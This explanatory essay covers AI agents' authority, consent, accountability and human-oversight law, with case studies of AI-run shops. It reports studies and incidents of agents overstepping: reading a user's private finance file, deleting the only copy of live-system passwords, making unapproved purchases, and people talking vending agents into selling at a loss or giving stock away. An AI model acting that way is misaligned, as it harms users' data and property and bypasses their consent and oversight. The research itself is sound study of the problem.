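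The 6,864 runs covered four models, each at low and high reasoning effort and in three harnesses. The agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and harness to 26.6% for the worst. One agent, asked to find a quarterly target in its workspace, searched the rest of the user's home directory and read a private finance file. Agents that completed more tasks were neither more nor less likely to exceed their authorisation.

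Overall, agents took forbidden actions about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1% of runs) as at low (19.3%). Whether the action would cause direct harm made no clear difference either. Ordinary pressures in the task led to forbidden actions in 23.5% of runs, compared with 17.6% for malicious instructions, so filtering out attacks would leave much of the problem in place.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, effort and type of task, but asking may not be what reduced overstepping, since a more cautious agent might both ask more and overstep less. Zhang and colleagues also write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised. However, they built every task around a known way of overstepping,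 and everyday errands may offer far fewer opportunities to do so.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied programming assistants on harmless requests. In one scenario, the user asks the assistant to tidy a folder containing some rubbish, two project files and the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but three of the four products tested deleted the passwords.

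They also ran 76 scenarios with and without a paragraph stating what the user had consented to. Without it, the share of runs in which Claude Code overstepped rose from 0% to 17.1% with one model, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first increase shrank to 2.6 percentage points in a broader set of scenarios that also varied four other features, so the paragraph helps but can't be relied on to prevent overstepping.

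The software around the model made a larger difference. In 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped 27.7% of the time in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which stops to ask whether to continue. The OpenHands figure excludes runs that timed out. A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), generated scenarios designed to bring out overstepping and recorded it in 19.5% of harmless tasks.

### If the agent can predict a yes

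Agents that overstep because they misread a request may improve, but the case is harder when an agent understands people very well. Suppose the workshop's agent predicts with 99% accuracy whether the owner would approve a purchase, and is sure she would approve this one. May it make the purchase without asking her?

If her consent matters only as information about what she wants, a good enough prediction can replace it. As with the cutting tools, a 1% chance of a €50 loss would then make asking her worth at most 50 cents.

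The calculation could include a penalty for acting without her say. If she would pay €1 per purchase to have the decision left to her, even when she would have said yes, asking gains €1.50, and better prediction can bring that gain no lower than €1. People who see consent as an act that changes what is allowed would still object, because they think the purchase is off limits until she permits it, whether or not she would mind or ever find out. If the agent made 100 purchases without asking, they would count all 100 as unauthorised, not only the one it got wrong.

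Medical ethicists have argued about a similar predictor for years. When patients can't decide for themselves, a relative usually has to make the choice the patient would have made. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites a review in which relatives got this wrong in about a third of hypothetical cases. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*. Researchers would survey many people about their background and the treatments they would want, and use the patterns to estimate what a particular patient would choose. Doctors and relatives could treat the estimate as a topic for discussion, as a default that a relative can overrule, or as a default that can be overruled only for compelling reasons.

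In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed a version that learns from the patient's own emails, medical records and questionnaire answers. Their later paper, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), reports that other researchers have built a prototype that is up to 70.6% accurate, at least as accurate as relatives are typically estimated to be. Assuming that an agent is 99% accurate is therefore generous for decisions this difficult, though perhaps not for decisions about cutting fluid.

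Critics raise several objections that greater accuracy wouldn't remove:

- Some argue that a decision made for a patient should rest on the patient's own reasons, which a machine cannot appreciate. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody asks this of relatives. A daughter who remembers what her father said he wanted may report it without understanding why.
- The philosopher Jakob Mainz argues that people also care how others work out their wishes, and may not want anyone to infer them from, say, their social media posts. Earp and colleagues would let people decide in advance whether to have a predictor and what it may read.
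- Annoni, whose objection *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* summarises, holds that autonomy means taking part in the decision, not just getting the right result. Earp and colleagues accept this, but answer that a prediction based on someone's own words and choices still preserves part of their agency.

The reply to Mainz is the most useful for AI agents, because it makes the predictor's authority depend on actual consent that the patient gave earlier. The workshop owner could likewise tell her agent, "Buy consumables whenever you're confident I'd agree." The agent would still be predicting, but she would have permitted it to act on its predictions.

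Funer and Hempeler defend the usual ranking, in which a patient's recorded wishes come before any inference about them. They quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who call such records "performative, not merely evidentiary", meaning that a signed refusal of treatment is itself a decision as well as evidence of what the patient would decide. Supporters of the predictor accept this ranking. They propose the predictor for people who can't be asked and have left no clear instructions, so their argument doesn't apply to an agent whose owner can be reached by text message.

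*Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) sets out the general objection to relying on consent that nobody gave. Consent is a power, and a power has an effect only when someone uses it. Similarly, a runner who would have won in other conditions doesn't get the medal. A second objection is that predicted consent adds no justification of its own. If an unconscious patient would accept a transfusion because she wants to live, her wish to live already justifies the transfusion.

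Enoch still thinks that predicted consent sometimes matters, because autonomy involves two values. One is *non-alienation*, which means that what happens to people fits their deep commitments. The other is *sovereignty*, which means having the final say. Predicted consent can serve only non-alienation. A transfusion that fits an unconscious patient's values treats her better than one that ignores them, although she still hasn't decided anything. In the workshop, a good predictor can stop the agent from buying things the owner would hate, but the agent's purchases still aren't her decisions.

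*Permissive consent* argues that consent takes more than a private state of mind. If so, even a perfect mind-reader could lack permission. In the paper's example, a woman wants a suitor to kiss her hand and has privately dropped any objection, but she says no because a richer suitor is watching. The first suitor kisses her hand anyway, and the paper concludes that he wrongs her, even though he guessed her wishes correctly. Other philosophers hold that consent is complete in the mind and that speaking only lets others know about it. Even on their view, consent is something a person must actually do, so a forecast that the owner *would* agree to a contract she has never considered isn't consent.

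An agent has the strongest case for relying on prediction when it can't ask and waiting would do harm. If a pipe bursts in the workshop while the owner is on her flight, the agent should call a plumber. The law recognizes a similar *agency of necessity*, which *Law at the Speed of AI* describes as a narrow exception that doesn't depend on the principal's consent. The agent should do no more than the emergency requires and tell her when she lands. This exception doesn't apply to the milling machine, because she can answer before the seller's deadline.

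Most small acts already have implied consent, and the owner can approve many of the others in advance. An agent that needs permission therefore doesn't have to ask before every act, though defenders of prediction can fairly say that it would be useless if it did.

### Standing permissions and written rules

A *standing permission* allows a class of future acts. The owner might write: "Until the end of June, you may buy consumables from our three usual suppliers, up to €100 an order and €500 a month. Ask me about anything else, and always about debt." If 180 of the next 200 purchases fit the rule, she has already decided those as a class and only has to answer questions about the other 20.

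*DelegationBench* gives some reason to expect agents to follow such a rule when it is clear. The rule also settles cases where reasonable people disagree, as the three students did, because it only has to reflect what this owner wants. But a model that follows rules in a test may still miss one during a long task, so it is safer for the payment software to enforce the limits as well.

Software can also derive the limits from a single request. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a system that allows the operations a user's task implies, down to details such as the recipient and the amount, and shows a permission dialog for anything else. If the user says "Pay the haulier's invoice", the agent can pay the right sum to the right account without asking, but a different account number brings up the dialog. The system alerts the user whenever it blocks an operation, so she can approve an exception.

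Permissions can outlast the reasons for them. The owner may let the agent share delivery dates with a haulier in March and forget about it, and by September the haulier may belong to a competitor. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examined eight agents in commercial use and showed on three systems that old permissions could still be exploited after circumstances had changed. Matching each act more precisely to the original permission reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. An expiry date helps because it makes the owner review the permission, but the haulier could still be sold the day after she renews it.

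Withdrawing a permission is harder when agents delegate to other agents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that another agent may continue as if the consent still applied, and that whoever received the data may already have stored it. The owner's withdrawal therefore has to reach every agent that relied on her permission, and it can't undo the disclosures they have already made.

A more capable agent can help her write better rules. After she has approved 40 orders of cutting fluid in a row, it might ask, "Shall I buy this without asking from now on, up to €60?" Her past answers are good evidence that she will agree, and they help the agent choose which rule to propose, but the rule takes effect only when she says yes.

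## Who answers for what the agent does

According to a maxim usually attributed to IBM, a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". The maxim's origin is uncertain. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, reports that the first person to share the typed page was probably a Twitter user, who posted it in February 2017 and said it came from a 1979 internal IBM training. A flood destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's archivist searched several times without finding a copy, but this is weak evidence against the story because branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived.

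Whoever wrote it, the maxim depends on an argument that we can check step by step:

- Someone must answer for a serious act.
- A machine can't answer for anything.
- Only a person who decided on the act can answer for it.
- Therefore, a person must decide on every serious act.

If the argument is right, the workshop owner's standing permissions are not enough for serious acts, because she allowed a class of purchases without deciding on the particular one that went wrong.

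Answering for an act can mean explaining it, compensating the people it harmed, or taking the blame and any punishment. One party need not do all three. An insurer, for example, can pay for a car crash without explaining it or being at fault. The argument may therefore hold for punishment but not for compensation.

### Can a machine answer for itself?

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term *responsibility gap*. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) summarises his reasoning. People normally hold a manufacturer responsible for a product's defects, but that seems unfair if the manufacturer could neither foresee nor control what the product does. Society then has to ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do. Krook extends this to AI agents. The developer can't predict what an agent will do for a particular user, and the user can't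 predict what it will do with her instructions. Legally, the agent is not a person and has no intentions.

An agent can produce an explanation, as the one in the PocketOS case did, but the explanation may be inaccurate. It can't pay compensation unless someone gives it money. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in a 2007 article on autonomous weapons that a machine cannot be punished if it cannot suffer. He thought it would also be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for what a truly autonomous weapon chose to do, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons. A developer can retrain or delete a model that has done harm, which may prevent a repeat, but this is closer to repair than punishment.

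In 2022 Peter Königs, another philosopher, asked those who believe in responsibility gaps to say more clearly when the gaps occur and why they would be so bad. With most of today's agents, it is hard to say when a gap would occur. An owner who gives an agent her bank details knows that it sometimes makes mistakes, even if she can't predict the next one. She can answer for taking that risk, as a driver who sets out on an icy road can answer for a skid.

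In the PocketOS case, the cloud provider, the company and the agent's developers could each have prevented the deletion. Krook calls this the problem of "many hands", where so many people contribute to a bad outcome that it is hard to single one out. This makes responsibility hard to divide, but it is a different problem from having nobody to hold responsible.

Another proposal would give some agents limited legal standing of their own. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. Courts could then penalize an agent without giving it a vote or settling whether it is conscious. The paper cites maritime law as a precedent. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and, if the owner doesn't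 appear, sell it to pay the claim.

Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner died. If it caused harm, a court could seize its funds or "arrest" its software. The agent would first need what they call an address, such as an entry in a public register, so that courts could identify and reach it.

This proposal is most useful for agents without an owner. The workshop's agent has an owner, and giving the agent separate legal standing might help her avoid paying. If the agent signed for the €19,000 milling machine in its own name with €200 in its account, the seller might be able to recover only the €200. Arresting a ship works because ships are valuable. Lawmakers could require agents to hold a deposit or insurance, but a person or company would have to provide the money. Krook also considers holding agents themselves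 responsible but finds the idea unsatisfying in practice.

### Liability without a decision

The law can require people to pay compensation for acts they did not decide on. In many legal systems, employers must pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, including ones the employer knew nothing about. German law makes the keeper of a car liable for injuries it causes on the road, even if the keeper did nothing wrong.

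Contracts can also bind people who never saw them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, lets two parties' electronic agents form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed the agents' actions. Under a rule like that, an owner could be bound to buy a milling machine that her agent ordered while she slept.

Companies have tried to avoid liability by blaming the software. In 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline's actual policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this. Although no employee had decided to give Moffatt the wrong answer, it found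 that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded him about C$650 in damages.

California has since ruled out a similar excuse. Under AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences, such as that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. A careful owner whose agent does something nobody could have foreseen may therefore owe nothing, leaving the victim to bear the loss. *Strict liability*, which requires payment without proof of fault, would close this legal version of Matthias's gap.

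It can make sense to make someone pay for an agent's act that she didn't choose, because she controls how much checking the agent gets. Suppose the workshop's agent prepares customers' orders, and one order in 1,000 contains a mistake that costs the customer €5,000, so the expected harm is €5 per order. A check takes €1 worth of the owner's time and catches half the mistakes.

| | One mistake in 1,000 orders | One mistake in 10,000 orders |
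|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per order, without a check | €5.00 | €0.50 |
| Harm that a check prevents | €2.50 | €0.25 |
| Owner's gain from checking if the customer bears the loss | −€1.00 | −€1.00 |
| Owner's gain from checking if she bears the loss | €1.50 | −€0.75 |

If the customer bears the loss from a mistake, the owner's only financial reason to check the agent's orders is her reputation. If the owner bears the loss, she checks the less reliable agent's orders but stops once the agent is ten times better. A more capable agent therefore leaves her fewer decisions to make, but she is still liable for each remaining mistake.

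This arrangement works only if the owner can pay and money can make up for the harm. Insurance helps her pay, but money can't make up for a death.

Criminal law fits the original argument better, because most serious crimes require a guilty mind. In Krook's example, a user gives an agent a lawful goal, and the agent pursues it by committing a crime with the help of hired workers who don't know what they are part of. The user didn't intend the crime, the workers are innocent, and the agent can't legally intend anything. Krook proposes strict liability for users and workers where the risk is common knowledge, and separate offences for people who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards. Developers would be liable for public harm and systemic risks.

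Convicting people who meant no harm is a serious step, and legal systems mostly reserve it for lesser offences. But requiring a person to approve each act wouldn't necessarily establish a guilty mind, because a user could approve a payment without realising that it funds a crime.

### Answering to the person affected

Some people want an explanation more than they want money. Suppose 40 people apply to be the workshop's apprentice, the agent ranks them, and a 17-year-old gets a rejection email. He has no claim to compensation, since nobody owed him the job, but he would like to know why he didn't get it.

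Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that the person an agent works for owes such an answer even if she did nothing wrong. They call this *strict moral answerability* and base it on her earlier opportunity to take precautions. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent sorts her email, drafts replies and turns down unimportant requests, handling dozens of messages an hour. If it wrongly turned away a student, she could not simply tell him that the agent did it. She would have to account for her choice to use the agent and for the rules she set for it.

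The workshop's owner could answer the applicant in the same way. She might explain that she had told the agent to look for good marks in mathematics, and why a machinist needs them. But she couldn't tell him what she thought of his letter about rebuilding his grandfather's lathe, because she never read it. She is answerable for the rules she set, but if he is entitled to have a person consider his own case, someone has to read his application.

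People disagree about whether he is entitled to that. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that in a democracy, people who judge others should themselves be liable to the same kind of judgement. Unlike a juror, a machine could never become a defendant. This objection would apply however accurately machines judged. Another argument is that a person can notice when a rule fits a case badly and make an exception, though a more capable agent might learn to do this too.

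In a 2020 article, the legal scholar Aziz Huq was sceptical of a general right to a human decision, because people can be biased and unable to explain their judgements. He preferred a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. The applicant might have had a better chance with the agent if the owner would otherwise have skimmed 40 letters on a Sunday evening.

The disagreement is partly about whether being judged by a person matters in itself or only as a way to get fair and accurate decisions. If it is only a means, the case for human judgment weakens as agents improve. If it matters in itself, it still matters only for decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a prison sentence, so the workshop's supplier of cutting fluid can't reasonably insist on dealing with a human customer.

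The applicant might also be satisfied if he could ask a person with the power to change the result to reconsider his case. This would take much less of the owner's time than reading every letter, because few people would ask. But it would miss applicants who don't know that the agent made a mistake or don't feel able to complain.

### Meaningful human control

A person can fairly answer for an agent only if she has some control over it. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for *meaningful human control*. As Baum and colleagues explain them, the first, *tracking*, requires that the system would have acted differently if the relevant people's reasons had been different. The second, *tracing*, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to take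 moral responsibility for it.

A system can track people's immediate reasons but miss their wider ones. Baum and colleagues discuss the example of a self-driving car that correctly slows, merges and gives way to pedestrians, but does not account for the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the workshop's agent might find the best price on every order without accounting for the owner's wish to keep a struggling local supplier in business.

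Neither condition requires a person to approve each act. An agent can meet both while its owner is asleep, if she understands what it can do and its purchases would change with her plans. Even if she approves every payment, it fails both when she doesn't understand what she is approving and it would have proposed the same purchases whatever she wanted. A more capable agent may track her reasons better but make tracing harder, because fewer people understand what it can do.

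Baum and colleagues would therefore move much of the owner's work to before and after the agent acts. She first sets out rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must come back to her. Afterwards she inspects the records and revises the rules. They sort failures into four types, and each points to a different place to look for whoever is responsible. For the workshop, the types might look like this:

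| Where it failed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Specification | The owner never told the agent to avoid debt |
| Translation | She did, but the software turned this into a rule about bank loans only |
| Compliance | The agent had the right rule and signed a credit agreement anyway |
| Inspection | The agreement was in last month's records and nobody noticed it |

This account is philosophical, and experiments have yet to show that owners can write such rules well. Baum and colleagues discuss the risk that the process gives people an illusion of control. Still, the account shows that an owner can take real responsibility for an agent without deciding on each act.

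### Blame without control

An approval gate can look like a quick way to close a responsibility gap. The reason is clearest in a formal definition from Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, which applies when several parties act in turn, each knowing what the earlier ones did:

a party is responsible = the harm happened, and that party had an action that would have prevented it, whatever the later parties did

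Suppose two factories beside a river each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. Factory A acts first, and factory B sees what A has done.

| Factory A | Factory B | Are the fish dead? | Who is responsible under the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | No | Nobody needs to be |
| Holds back | Dumps | Yes | B |
| Dumps | Holds back | Yes | Nobody |
| Dumps | Dumps | Yes | Nobody |

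If A dumps, B can no longer save the fish. But A couldn't have guaranteed their survival either, because B might have dumped after A held back. The definition therefore leaves a gap even when A alone poisons the river, though most people would blame A for causing the deaths.

Jiang and Naumov ask who is responsible for the gap. If A had held back, B would have been responsible for any deaths, so A is responsible for nobody being accountable. They call this *second-order responsibility*. With more parties, one may also have to ask who is responsible for the gap in second-order responsibility, and so on. They prove that if each party acts once, this process always finds a responsible party within as many steps as there are parties.

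A person at the end of the sequence who can veto the whole thing could always have prevented the harm, so the definition makes her responsible every time it happens. A company could then close any responsibility gap on paper by hiring someone to click "approve". But the definition assumes that she knows everything the earlier parties did. A real reviewer may see only a short request and have a few seconds to answer it.

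The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the result a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator, who had little control over what happened, absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

It can be hard to say whether an operator had enough control to deserve the blame. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. US safety investigators found that the operator in the driving seat had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for assessing the risks poorly and supervising its operators ineffectively. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors did not charge the company, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.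 She bore some of the blame because she could have watched the road and braked. But Uber had designed her job, which was to watch a machine that rarely needed help.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how the choices open to an overseer affect how responsible she feels. The 274 participants, recruited online, each watched ten 40-second videos from an autonomous delivery drone. In every video, the drone got into difficulty, and participants had up to seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI greyed out any it classed as unsafe, so each participant had either six, four, two or one to choose from in all ten videos. In the first nine videos, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the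 drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood it less. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly. An interface can therefore remove bad options without weakening an overseer's sense of responsibility, as long as she still has at least two to choose from.

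The restrictions improved accuracy only in the group with a single action. These participants could get the right result by pressing the one button that worked, so the AI was in effect making the decision. This design produced the best decisions but left people feeling least responsible for them. Faas and colleagues ask whether it makes sense to require human oversight in such cases, since the person adds little to safety and doesn't feel answerable for the result.

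Responses to the tenth video also show that people can feel responsible without having control. No available action could have saved the drone, yet participants who had several to choose from felt more responsible than those who had one. Even two useless options may be enough to make an overseer blame herself, and Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices. Participants could also refuse every action, but they did so in less than 2% of decisions, probably because refusing wouldn't have helped the drone.

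The participants were not experienced overseers, and nothing real was at stake. The experiment also measured how responsible people felt, which may differ from how much others would blame them. It is unclear whether having no choice shifted responsibility to the AI, because the abstract reports no change while the results include a significant difference between the group with one action and the group with six.

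### What the law requires in December 2026

Some legal rules on human involvement require a person to make the decision. Others require a person to review it if someone objects, or only to have the power to step in. The main EU rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. For military force, there are mostly political commitments rather than laws.

| Rule | What it covers | What it asks of a person |
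|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, general rule | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on someone | Make the decision |
| GDPR Article 22, exceptions for contracts and explicit consent | The same decisions | Review the decision if the person affected asks |
| AI Act Article 14, general rule (not yet in application) | High-risk AI systems | Be able to understand, override and stop the system |
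| AI Act Article 14, extra rule (not yet in application) | Remote biometric identification, with exceptions | Two people confirm a match before anyone acts on it |
| US Defense Department directive (2023) | Autonomous weapons | Exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| US–China statement (2024) | Use of nuclear weapons | Keep control of the decision |

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention as examples. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for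 human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

Rubber-stamping an automated decision doesn't exempt it from Article 22. Having one company calculate a score and another act on it doesn't necessarily do so either, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A woman had been refused a loan because of her score, and SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, there would be a gap in protection, because the scorer wouldn't count as making a decision and the lender wouldn't know how the score was calculated.

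The ruling concerned credit, but similar reasoning could apply to hiring the apprentice. If the owner interviews only the agent's top five applicants and never looks at the other 35, the ranking could well count as the decision to reject them. To make that decision herself, she would have to consider their applications and be willing to depart from the ranking.

The EU may still change Article 22. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording it to state when organisations can take solely automated decisions, for example when a contract makes them necessary, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*. A draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop this change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights group EDRi. The Council agreed its negotiating position on the wider package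 on 21 October 2026 and was due to begin talks with the European Parliament next, White reported the following day in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The existing article applies until the EU adopts a new text.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires less. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, but these people don't generally have to approve each output before it takes effect. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the official text.

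The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, though a false match in these areas can do a great deal of harm.

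Article 14 does not apply yet. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of such systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

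*Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) gives hiring and credit scoring as examples of Annex III uses. An agent that ranks apprentices would therefore probably fall under Article 14 from December 2027, while one that buys milling machines normally would not. For the ranking agent, the workshop would also have to assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority (Springlex, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*). In a firm of six people, that person is likely to be the owner.

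The Act also requires organisations that use AI systems to explain certain decisions. Under the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, someone who believes that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This duty applies even if no person made the decision.

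Military commitments are looser. In 2019, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One is that humans must remain responsible for decisions on using weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This is close to the IBM maxim, but the principles aren't binding and don't require a person to approve each attack. The US directive in the table doesn't specify what level of judgement is "appropriate". A commander might exercise that judgement by choosing the area and hours in which a weapon may operate, without seeing the individual targets.

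The clearest demand for a human decision concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. This was a political statement, with no means of checking whether either country complies.

Binding law on ordinary attacks assumes that a person decides to attack. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are not civilians. It doesn't specify how long before the strike they may decide. A commander who releases a weapon that will pick its own targets six hours later has planned an attack, but can't check targets the weapon hasn't picked yet.

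## Tasks that need a person on the spot

The workshop's agent has now found the right milling machine, and the owner has approved the purchase and will be accountable for it. But the machine is in a shed 200 kilometres away, and nobody has switched it on. Somebody may have to go there for any of four reasons, only some of which involve a human decision.

### Hands, senses, identity and company

| Need | At the shed | Does it take a human decision? |
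|---|---|---|
| Handling things | Clamping a steel block to the table and making a test cut | No, if the instructions cover every step |
| Sensing what no instrument reports | Listening for a worn spindle | Not about the purchase, but often about what to check next |
| Proving identity or witnessing | Signing the contract in front of a notary | Yes for the signer and the notary |
| Being with someone | Having coffee with the seller, whose late husband used the machine for 30 years | Not about the purchase |

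When a mechanic inspects a machine before a purchase, he supplies only labour for the test cut if the agent specifies the block, cutting tool and speed. It is harder to specify how he should listen to the machine. A vibration sensor could detect a worn bearing, so the agent needs him to listen for one only because nobody has fitted a sensor. But if he hears a rumble, he may take off a cover to look at the belt. The agent could not have listed every such step beforehand, partly because some of his skill is hard to put into words. He decides how to inspect the machine, while the agent or the person it works for decides whether to buy it.

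To open an account for the instalments, the owner may have to pass a *liveness check*, in which she turns her head in front of a camera to show that she is not a photograph. Only she can do this, but it involves no decision, unlike signing the contract. A notary's stamp also expresses a decision, because a notary, an official who certifies signatures, should refuse anyone who can't prove their identity or seems to be signing under pressure.

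The seller's wish for company is separate from the condition of the spindle. A robot with a good microphone could inspect the machine, but she would still have nobody to talk to about her husband.

### Shops run by an agent

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set it up with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, and people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. Anthropic employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Claude also charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a fridge where staff could take one for free, and it kept the price after a customer pointed this out.

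For a second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs used newer models and changed the set-up. In December 2025, Wall Street Journal reporters still talked one of these AI-run vending machines into giving away all its stock. By June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the office machine did about as well as people could.

In April 2026, Andon Labs moved on to a shop with full-time staff. Its founders signed a three-year lease in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, a budget of $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hours, and hired the staff. Luna watches the shop through security cameras. It failed to schedule any staff for the opening, according to SFist (2026).

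In its post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna writes that it approved staff rota changes and orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards without asking anyone first. When a checkout tool broke, it went to its "Board".

Felix Carson, the shop's clerk, does the physical work and makes more decisions than his job title suggests. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes him telling IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as though he ran the store and the AI, Luna, had a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check something in the back, because he would have to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster in photos of the floor and asked him to remove it. Carson still calls Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility about time off.

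Andon Labs believes that in August Luna became the first AI manager to fire a person. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, so for months it only gave warnings and arranged training. Andon Labs eventually asked it to look up its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

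It is hard to say who made that decision. According to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, Andon Labs says its managers step in only if Luna does something illegal or unethical, which would make their review a narrow veto. But they also chose when Luna should consider the matter. "We had to remind her to act", the company wrote in a blog post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), and without that reminder the employee might still work there.

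A café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 had similar trouble. Its manager, Mona, was an AI agent running on Google's Gemini with a budget of $21,000. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and got permits for outdoor tables, while baristas made the coffee and took instructions over Slack. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that by May the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000 of its budget. Mona had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. On some days it ordered bread too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

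The AI running Andon Labs' café in Stockholm also bought 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. The staff later put its strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them, according to Andon Labs' account in Willison (2026), *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

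Few of these mistakes happened because Mona lacked a body. A member of Andon Labs' staff thought Mona reordered supplies because its earlier orders had dropped out of its context window. An agent with a better memory would have bought fewer gloves, and an equipment list would have shown that there was no stove. The staff were useful mainly because they noticed errors that a better agent might not have made.

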